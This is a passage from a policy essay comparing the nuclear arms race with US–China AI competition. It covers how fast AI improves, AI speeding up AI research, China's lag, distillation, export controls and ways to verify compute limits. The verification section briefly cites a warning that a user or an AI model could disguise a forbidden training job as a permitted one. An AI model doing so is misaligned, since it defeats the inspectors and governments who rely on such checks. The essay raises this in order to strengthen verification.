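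State ownership would make diplomacy easier in some ways and harder in others. A government that owned its frontier laboratories could order them to stop, and its negotiators could question its own engineers. The commercial motive to hurry would weaken, but rivalry between agencies might take its place, as rivalry between the armed services did in the nuclear race. Beijing would also learn less from a secret national project than it does from today's companies, which publish test results and sell their models openly. Chinese leaders would have good reason to regard the project as a weapons programme.

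To keep a promise to Beijing, Washington would need the legal power to make every American developer stop a particular activity, and enough inspectors to know whether they had stopped. Congress could grant both and leave the companies in private hands, as it did with the chemical industry in 1998.

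## How fast AI changes, and how fast a rival catches up

Legal power over developers is of limited use if models change faster than governments can decide what to forbid. The pessimists' fourth premise is that models do change that fast, because AI capability changes within months. That claim conflates four quantities that don't always move together: how fast the best models improve, how often developers release new ones, how fast copies spread, and how long a rival takes to match a new capability (the catch-up lag). For example, a rival may stay years behind in a technology that improves quickly, or match every advance within weeks in one that improves slowly.

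Software improves and spreads more easily than warheads. Each bomb of the Nagasaki type needed about six kilograms of plutonium, so the United States had to build more reactors to make bombs much faster. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and then copies it for almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. The developer can improve the model by training it further on the same chips, and every customer can have the new version the same day. A model can also write code and run experiments to help develop its successor.

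### How fast the best models improve

The best-known measurements of AI progress are time horizons, and they come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR collects software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can mark automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed.
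3. It gives the model six attempts at each task.
4. It fits a curve to the results, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a person needs.

Here h is the time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The parameter b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks.

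A time horizon of 8 hours refers to how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the model works alone. The model usually finishes several times faster. A model with this horizon can't necessarily do a professional's daily work, because METR's human testers start each task without prior context, as a new employee would, and the tasks are much tidier than most paid work.

In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR found that the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found faster growth, with the horizon doubling every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. But the test was becoming too easy for models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest.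 *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by METR's Ajeya Cotra, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

In November, METR responded to this problem with a test that uses new and harder tasks, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). On this test, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. That is almost twice as fast as the original trend, though a little slower than METR's January figure for models since 2024. The estimates use different tasks, so the difference may mean nothing.

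The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in those completion times could more than double or halve the horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps, so some of the early growth was easy. The best models passed 30 minutes before March 2025, so that easier stretch can't explain their progress since.

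The more serious objection is that real work isn't like METR's tasks. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google report about AI in their own research. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolations give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply that AI reliably handles research tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

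Naam is right that METR's time horizons don't carry over to office work, but requiring 80 percent success makes a large difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. METR requires success only half the time, so the comparable horizon inside OpenAI is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27. The agents' performance on real work therefore lags well behind their test results, but it is also changing within months.

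Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. Hacking is similar because it is easy to check whether an attacker got into a network. So hacking, one of the abilities that governments most want to limit, is likely to be among those that improve fastest.

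### AI that speeds up AI research

In 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on performance data, computing records and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

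A doubling of progress requires a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much larger. (She took no part in METR's assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.) Her reasoning has three steps:

1. **From progress to algorithms.** Models improve through more compute and through better algorithms. Suppose each normally supplies half of the progress. If total progress doubles and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast.
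2. **From algorithms to labour.** Researchers need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model, R = √(L × C), where R is the rate of research, L is labour and C is the compute for experiments. Tripling R with the same C takes nine times the labour. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times for R, which gives four to nine times for L.
3. **Harder ideas.** Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the boost has to keep growing. She settles on about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

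The evidence for the doubling is weaker than the headline suggests. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the finding but concedes that the data from public models alone would also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers, so outsiders have to trust METR on the strongest part of its case.

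Some public data suggests that progress at the frontier had sped up by early 2026. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which the best models had been gaining 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gain takes about seven months. But Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and only four months. This is a rough check, because a few release dates could change the result.

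It is harder to say whether the acceleration will reinforce itself. METR found no bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but he is less sure what happens then. The doubling refutes some economists' view that a shortage of compute would prevent any large speed-up from extra labour. Such a shortage could still limit progress later, and some new algorithms may work only in much larger models, which need more chips to train.

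Faster research at the frontier also means that a lag of the same number of months represents a larger gap in ability. Suppose a rival is seven months behind when the leader doubles its speed, and the rival's speed stays the same. Over the next year, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the old pace, and the rival makes 12 months' worth. The gap therefore grows from 7 months of old-pace progress to 19. The rival ends the year where the leader was two and a half months into it, so it is nine and a half months behind. Its lag has grown by about a third, while the gap in ability has almost tripled.

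### Was the nuclear race slower?

The American stockpile grew from 9 warheads in 1946 to 18,638 in 1960. That is eleven doublings in fourteen years, or one about every 15 months. The average conceals a good deal, as the Department of Energy's and METR's figures show side by side:

| What doubled | Period | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| AI time horizon | 2019–2025 | about 7 |
| AI time horizon | METR's November 2026 estimate | 3.6 |
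| US warheads | 1946–1949 | 8.5 |
| US warheads | 1950–1960 | 20 |
| Total yield of US warheads | 1950–1955 | 7 |
| Total yield of US warheads | 1955–1960 | 21 |

These units are not comparable, because twice as many warheads could hit twice as many targets, as long as there were enough targets, but a model that handles tasks twice as long is not twice as dangerous or useful. The shape of the AI curve also depends on the scale. METR's time horizons grow exponentially, while Epoch's index shows much the same progress as a straight line.

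Still, the table suggests that nuclear technology also changed quickly while diplomats talked. In the early 1950s, when the hydrogen bomb arrived, the explosive power of the American stockpile doubled as fast as AI time horizons did between 2019 and 2025. AI time horizons are now doubling about twice as fast. The larger difference may come later, because the growth in warheads slowed. The stockpile did not double again after 1960, when the United States already had more warheads than worthwhile targets. Nobody knows where a similar limit for AI would lie.

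### New versions and copies

The first American bomb designed for mass production, the Mark 4, entered the stockpile in 1949, almost four years after Nagasaki. AI developers replace their products far more often. Between September 2024 and April 2025, four models each set a new record on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and in that time, according to Cotra, the estimated time horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve.

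Testers struggle to keep up with new models. An evaluation takes METR at least one or two weeks, and in mid-2026 it had no time horizon estimate for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Any rule that names particular models will soon be out of date, so a review before each release is more practical. The June 2026 executive order gives the US government up to 30 days with a model, and at November's rate the frontier time horizon grows by about a fifth in that time.

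How quickly copies of an AI model spread depends on whether its developer publishes the weights. Published weights can spread worldwide within hours. Because open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months in early 2026, an ability that only three American companies had in January could be available for download by May. When a company keeps its weights, copies hardly spread at all. Customers only rent the model, so Anthropic could switch off two of its models for everyone in June.

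A copied model also needs hardware to run on. One person can use a small model on a laptop, but running thousands of copies of a frontier model takes a data centre full of advanced chips. Someone who stole the weights of an American model would still have too few of those chips.

### How far behind China is

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about 49 months after the United States did, and took 37 months to match the first American hydrogen device. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Ahmed's estimate of up to nine months, from late November 2026, is within that range. The atomic lag was thus at least five times as long as the current one.

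The gap is hard to measure because models arrive in steps. Suppose the American frontier stands at 100 points in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October. It beats January's model but not July's, so it is between three and nine months behind. A straight line between the two American models reaches 105 in April, which makes the lag six months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers such trend lines because comparing single models will overstate or understate the gap.

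Gaps measured in percent are even less useful. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April, from Stanford's AI Index, that the best American model led by 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These figures can't be compared with the 28 percent gap in December on Artificial Analysis's harder test, because a lead looks smaller on an easy test when every good model scores near the top.

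A short lag also matters more when the technology moves quickly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a leader seven months ahead can handle tasks almost four times as long as its rival can, and a leader nine months ahead can handle tasks nearly six times as long. For comparison, the United States had about twelve times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1955. The Soviet Union had roughly 200 that year, a total the United States had passed by 1950. It was therefore at least five years behind in numbers, although it had tested its first bomb four years after the United States.

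### How rivals catch up

Espionage gave the Soviet Union much of what it needed for its first bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, independently gave away information about the same design. Beria wanted a bomb he knew would work, so the device the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

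The Soviet Union knew the atomic bomb's design but lacked enough uranium to build it. Kurchatov estimated that about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide seized in Germany saved a year. Even so, the first Soviet reactor that could make plutonium for bombs started only in June 1948, and the test followed fourteen months later. Soviet physicists seem to have worked out the decisive idea for the hydrogen bomb largely by themselves, but it still took them less time than the atomic bomb because they already had laboratories, reactors and experienced people.

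The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying that secrecy won't buy much time for AI safety either. As Hatz summarises his argument, key ideas would leak even from an AI project as well guarded as Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind. But today's AI companies are far more open than Los Alamos, and a competitor has several legal ways to learn from them:

- **Published research.** Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a public paper in 2017. Chinese researchers contribute heavily too, and Caixin Global credits China with 41 percent of top AI papers.
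- **Open-weight models.** A developer can download a rival's model, study it and train it further. American companies use Chinese open-weight models in this way as well.
- **Hiring.** ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui from Google in 2025 to lead its basic AI research, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI.

Chinese developers can also train on an American model's outputs, a technique called distillation. A developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek improved several smaller models with about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own R1 model. That is legal, but doing the same with a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with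 Claude. Anthropic competes with all three and wants tighter controls on China, so it isn't neutral, but it is the company that can see the accounts.

Distillation works only because American companies sell access to their models. The early nuclear race had no equivalent, because nobody sold access to bombs. A government that kept its best models secret would close this route and stop much of the flow of published research. Private control therefore makes it harder for American developers to stay ahead, as well as harder for Washington to bind them. American companies have started to block suspicious accounts, and Ahmed lists this, along with export controls and the immaturity of Chinese chips, among the reasons Chinese models may fall further behind.

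### Export controls

If ideas are hard to keep from a rival, a government can try to withhold materials instead. In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint trust to buy up the world's uranium, starting with the rich ore of the Belgian Congo. General Groves believed that the Soviet Union had little good ore and might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union took four years because it found uranium in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. The shortage delayed the first Soviet reactors, but far less than Groves had hoped.

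Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, and they are much harder to get from another supplier. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. After Washington's first export controls in October 2022, Nvidia designed slower chips that complied with the rules, and DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on 2,048 of them. Washington banned the sale of those chips to China in October 2023. But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful but older chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

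The evidence on whether the chip controls have lengthened China's lag is mixed. Epoch's seven-month average covers only years when the controls were in force, so it cannot show how far behind China would have been without them. On Bloomberg's measure, the gap fell to a record low in June 2026, nearly four years after the controls began, which weakens the case for them. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts thought Chinese companies were making up for scarce chips with more efficient methods. Supporters of the controls can point to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the chip ban worried him more than money did.

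One explanation that fits both is that the controls leaked. Chinese companies had chips from before the ban, slower chips they could buy legally, smuggled chips, and chips rented in Southeast Asia. The rules of November 2026 restrict those rentals, and the delays at Z.AI and Moonshot are the clearest sign so far that the controls hurt. But the new rules can't explain the large American lead of early December, because the models in that ranking finished training before the rules could have had much effect. A fair test has to wait for the next generation of Chinese models.

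The controls will matter more if AI takes over AI research. China's data-centre capacity, measured in electric power, is 43 percent of America's, and its share of compute is probably lower because its chips are worse. Cotra's formula for the speed of research is R = √(L × C), where L is labour and C is compute. If China had the same researchers as America but 43 percent of the compute, it would do research at about 66 percent of America's speed. If AI does the researchers' work, labour also depends on compute, and the speed falls to 43 percent. China could then have a copy of the best American model and still fall behind because it had too few chips to run it.

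For the same reason, Beijing has a strong incentive to back Huawei's effort to make advanced chips at home. Export controls may therefore lengthen the lag for some years and then shorten it, if they lead China to build a chip industry that it would not have built while it could buy from Nvidia. The uranium trust had no such effect, because the Soviet Union would have looked for ore anyway.

### What stays slow

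The time it takes to build factories limits how fast AI software can advance. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there at the end of 2024. New power stations and transmission lines often take as long. Installing chips can be much faster, and in 2024 xAI put 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis and had them running in 122 days. But xAI could buy finished chips, and a country that can't has to build the plants first. These delays give negotiators something to work with that changes over years rather than months, since the number of advanced chips in the world next summer depends mostly on factories that already exist.

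Armies and businesses are also slow to adopt AI. If Scharre is right that the US military is five to ten years behind the frontier in using AI, then a model's score in November is a poor guide to the balance of power in December. Even OpenAI, which has a strong incentive to use its own models well, gets uneven results. Its agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but on only 25 percent of tasks in writing code to serve models to users. Cyberattacks are the main exception to this slow adoption.

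Both delays weaken the pessimists' case, and the history of the bomb weakens it further. The first test came only three and a half years after Roosevelt's approval, even though the bomb needed enormous factories. DuPont began building the first large reactor at Hanford in October 1943 and had it running less than a year later. Diplomacy at the time was absent rather than slow. Truman first mentioned the bomb to Stalin on 24 July 1945, eight days after the test, saying only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin already knew about it from his spies. Chinese leaders today can read test results for the latest American models within days of release, though not for the stronger models that the companies keep to themselves.

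## What inspectors can see in each case

An agreement can be verified if breaking it leaves traces that the other side can find in time to respond. The pessimists' fifth premise is that nuclear weapons leave such traces and software does not. The claim about nuclear weapons is fair for the period after about 1960, when satellites began to photograph missile sites, but for most of the early arms race neither side could see much of what the other was building.

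### What nuclear inspectors count

Every atomic bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Countries can make these only in specialised plants, and both give off radiation that instruments can detect. Plant operators declare what they hold to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and leave cameras running. They are looking for the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA calls each of these a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for one bomb. They aim to detect the loss of plutonium within about a month if it is ready for use in a bomb.

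Records of nuclear material are never exact. A large plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel can handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If its measurements are off by 1 percent, 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could disappear without showing up in the records. Cameras, seals and frequent stocktaking make up for some of this error. Nuclear verification has always offered a good chance of catching a cheat rather than certainty, and it is reasonable to hold AI verification to the same standard.

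Nuclear tests are easier to detect. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris, and an American weather plane collected some from the first Soviet test five days later. Underground explosions shake the ground much as small earthquakes do. In 1963 the two sides could not agree on how many visits inspectors would need to tell the explosions from earthquakes, so that year's test ban treaty left underground tests out.

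Missile silos take months to dig, and satellites can photograph them. When Washington and Moscow first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, they limited launchers, largely because satellites could count them. Later treaties let inspectors get closer. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that any trained expert could check such a measurement, whereas AI has no comparable test for a harmful system before it does harm.

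### Before the satellites

In 1946 a senator asked Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos, what instrument could find an atomic bomb hidden in a city. "A screwdriver," he said, meaning that someone would have to open every crate. Oppenheimer and other advisers to the State Department concluded that year that inspection alone could not stop governments with their own nuclear industries from making bombs, so they wanted an international authority to own the dangerous plants.

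American intelligence was poor too. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most probably get its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one within two months. President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the two countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dismissed the idea as spying. American U-2 spy planes then flew over the Soviet Union about two dozen times in four years. In August 1960 the first successful spy satellite brought back pictures of more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined.

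Monitoring AI today looks more like monitoring nuclear weapons in 1955 than in 1972. Governments can find large data centres by satellite but have no agreed way to learn what runs inside them. Pessimists who compare AI with the nuclear inspections of the 1970s and 1980s are therefore comparing a new problem with one that people had worked on for thirty years. Their best reply is that satellites let each nuclear power check on the other without permission, and nobody has invented anything similar for software.

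### Two kinds of dual use

AI has both civilian and military uses, but so do rockets, ships and reactors, and rivals have limited all of those. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two separate properties to explain why some dual-use technologies are harder to limit than others. The first is distinguishability, which depends on what a technology looks like, how its makers develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from civilian to military use. If the two uses look alike, an agreement needs more inspection. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If they use it everywhere, each inspection reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

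A technology that is both hard to distinguish and deeply integrated falls into what they call the "dead zone", where inspectors need to see a great deal and no government will let them. Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies. Some changed character over time, which gave them 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Used throughout the economy or armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Fewest obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Limits with few or restricted inspections. |
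| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyberweapons and satellites after 1970. Almost no agreements. |

Rockets moved out of the difficult group because of how governments chose to deploy them. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and similar pads for spacecraft and warheads. The United States wanted to inspect both kinds of site, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets were not, so the United States could drop its demand for inspections.

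Limits on anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, were hard to verify. In talks on banning these weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle, because a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the inspections needed to settle such questions could "create an unacceptable risk" by revealing other secrets.

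The theory fits these cases well, though five is a small number to base a general rule on. One of the five did produce a treaty, the 1972 ban on biological weapons, but it had no inspections and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale.

### From reactors to weights

**Reactors** have few uses, but civilian and military ones are hard to tell apart. The same reactor can make electricity and plutonium, so inspectors have to go inside, though they learn little there about a country's tanks or submarines. In 1967, West German officials worried that Moscow would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. They accepted inspections anyway, and saw an advantage in showing Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

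Warheads are hard to inspect, even though they are easy to distinguish from other technology because they have almost no civilian use and only a few military ones. They are small and easy to hide, and a close look reveals their design. The 1972 agreement therefore counted launchers instead.

**Chips** do badly on both dimensions because the same processor can run a chatbot or plan an air strike, and every industry wants it. However, an inspector who only counts chips learns how much computing power a country has and where it is. That information could help a rival bomb the chips, but it doesn't reveal any algorithms.

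Training runs are harder to inspect. Developers use much the same methods whether the finished model will write advertisements or attack networks, so an inspector would have to see the data and the code to learn its purpose. The size of a run is easier to detect, since a big one occupies thousands of chips for weeks and uses a great deal of electricity.

**Weights** are the hardest to inspect. They emit nothing a sensor could detect, they fit on a portable drive, and an inspector with access to them could steal them. A ban on possessing specific weights would be almost impossible to verify once anyone had made a secret copy.

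Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, so they did not classify chips. They say that including components would have made their theory look stronger, because no treaty limits them, but they concede that governments had little reason to want such treaties. Their evidence therefore can't show whether governments could limit chips if they wanted to.

The dead zone is a problem for agreements that allow civilian use and forbid military use. A limit on the size of training runs would apply to both, so inspectors wouldn't need to know what a run was for. The 1963 treaty likewise banned every nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, including those that American engineers hoped to use to dig harbours. Such a rule also forbids a lot of harmless work, which is a bigger drawback for AI because far more people want large models than wanted to dig harbours with nuclear explosions.

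### Counting compute

Compute is the best candidate for an AI equivalent of plutonium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons: large training runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, governments can deny people advanced chips, and the amount of computing can be expressed as a number. That number is usually a count of operations, each a single addition or multiplication.

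A system of checks would have to answer two questions: what are the declared data centres doing, and are there any undeclared ones? Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would start with the chips. (They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence.) The process would run roughly like this:

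1. Each country declares its data centres and lists its AI chips in a registry. Inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras so that none leaves unnoticed.
2. Chip factories report every new chip, and the registry follows it to its owner. Very few factories can make the best ones, so Scher and Thiergart think this is more reliable than searching the countryside for secret data centres.
3. Operators keep a log of what their chips did. Inspectors check samples of the log, for example by repeating part of a declared job on computers that both sides trust.
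4. Inspectors add up the hours that nobody has accounted for and ask whether they would be enough for a forbidden training run.

The last step is to calculate whether the chip-hours inspectors can't account for would be enough for a banned training run. Suppose an agreement bans runs of more than 10^26 operations, and a chip of the kind Nvidia sold in 2023 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run at the limit would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. A data centre with that many chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that 90 percent of those hours went to serving customers, the rest are enough for only about a tenth of a banned run. But a developer could use those hours every month and finish the run in ten months, so inspectors need either more complete records of chip use or a way to show that the leftover hours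 didn't belong to one long job.

Remote checks could replace some visits. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds can't be more than 600 kilometres from the server. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answer, because anyone who extracts it can answer from somewhere else.

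Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. The outside connection would be fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for the group to take part in a large training run. Inspectors could verify this by checking the cables, without looking at the code.

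### What is ready

For *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found six largely independent ways to check an agreement. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. The table covers most of these. It also includes inspections and location signals, from Scher and Thiergart, and operation counters, from Ansari, who rated 20 hardware methods for readiness.

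| Check | What the other side learns | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Number and type of chips, layout of the site | Usable now |
| Location signals from chips | Rough location | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| Power readings | How busy the site is | Usable for rough estimates |
| Taps on data between chips | Potentially everything, unless the device hides it | Needs development |
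| Repeating parts of a run | Code and data, inside a shared facility | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Operation counters in chips | Total computing done | Years away |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever staff know and will tell | Usable now, results uncertain |

Most of the methods that are ready are old and depend on people and access. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (September 2026) rates visits by inspectors as established but invasive, and video inspections as "relatively established". *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors.

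The less intrusive methods will take longer. Ansari estimates that operation counters will take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it will take another four years before enough chips have them. If work started now, that would happen between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Software that recognises AI training from power and network readings has reached 95 percent accuracy on cooperative users, but nobody has systematically tested it on people trying to fool it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a user, or an AI model, could disguise a forbidden job as a permitted one.

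Researchers have made some progress on verification. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the single connection between a data centre and the outside world, which gives inspectors less to watch than thousands of chips would. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, considers three approaches and finds that they vary in maturity and need more testing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, is more hopeful. It concludes that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, governments could check compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

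These assessments differ less than they seem to. All of them imply that two governments could soon verify compliance with simple rules about large sites if both were willing to admit inspectors, and would otherwise have to wait for better hardware. Whether Washington and Beijing would admit inspectors is a political question, and the precedents from 1955 and 1964 are discouraging.

Ansari suggests that hardware such as a chip may be good enough if it reveals tampering, even if it can't prevent it. Similarly, anyone with pliers can break the seal on a plutonium container, but the broken seal shows that somebody has opened the container.

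### Why a fixed limit wears out

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. As developers build bigger data centres, more models cross that threshold, including some that are no longer remarkable, so the rule can end up covering too many models. It can also miss models it should cover, because better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing, which makes models below the threshold more capable.

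The second problem is the serious one for an arms control agreement. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a run that needs 10^26 operations when a treaty takes effect soon needs much less:

| Years after the treaty | Operations for the same ability | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
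|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 12,500 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1,600 |

By the fourth year the run would be legal and small enough to hide. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so their methods might miss it. If AI made algorithms improve three times as fast, the compute needed would fall 512-fold in two years instead of eightfold.

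Physics sets a minimum on the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, so eighty years of better design have reduced it by perhaps a third. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms, and the US government has since said that four can be enough. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for the computing power an AI system needs.

Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but they would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, and developers keep their best algorithms secret. They could also restrict the research itself. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Research restrictions would be much harder to check than a limit on big training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI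 Research* suggests that inspectors could review training data for forbidden improvements, but acknowledges that the methods need more work.

A fixed limit would still help by slowing progress at the frontier for some years, since developers could not simply use more compute. Negotiators would have to use those years to agree on something better.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Ansari describes one academic version, by Haydn Belfield, which combines an International AI Agency with an agreement on chips modelled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

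In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe call an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed for large general-purpose models, because inspectors would need the algorithms, the training data and details of how the owner uses the model. They would rather have leading states and companies agree to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Their objection is convincing against an agency that examined models, but weaker against one that counted chips, which is closer to what the IAEA does with plutonium.

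The IAEA is also a poor precedent because it never policed the US–Soviet arms race. It checks that countries *without* nuclear weapons don't divert material to make them, while the recognised nuclear powers let it into civilian sites of their choosing. The United States and the Soviet Union checked on each other with satellites and, from the late 1980s, their own inspectors. An AI agency on the IAEA's pattern might help the United States and China keep dangerous systems out of other countries' hands, but it would not limit either of them.

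The agency's history also shows the danger of checking only what a country declares. Inspectors visited Iraq regularly in the 1980s but missed a large secret weapons programme, parts of it at a site they knew. They found it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, and the agency then sought wider powers to inspect undeclared sites. An AI agency would need such powers from the start, because a data centre is easier to disguise than a uranium plant.

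### The case against any agreement

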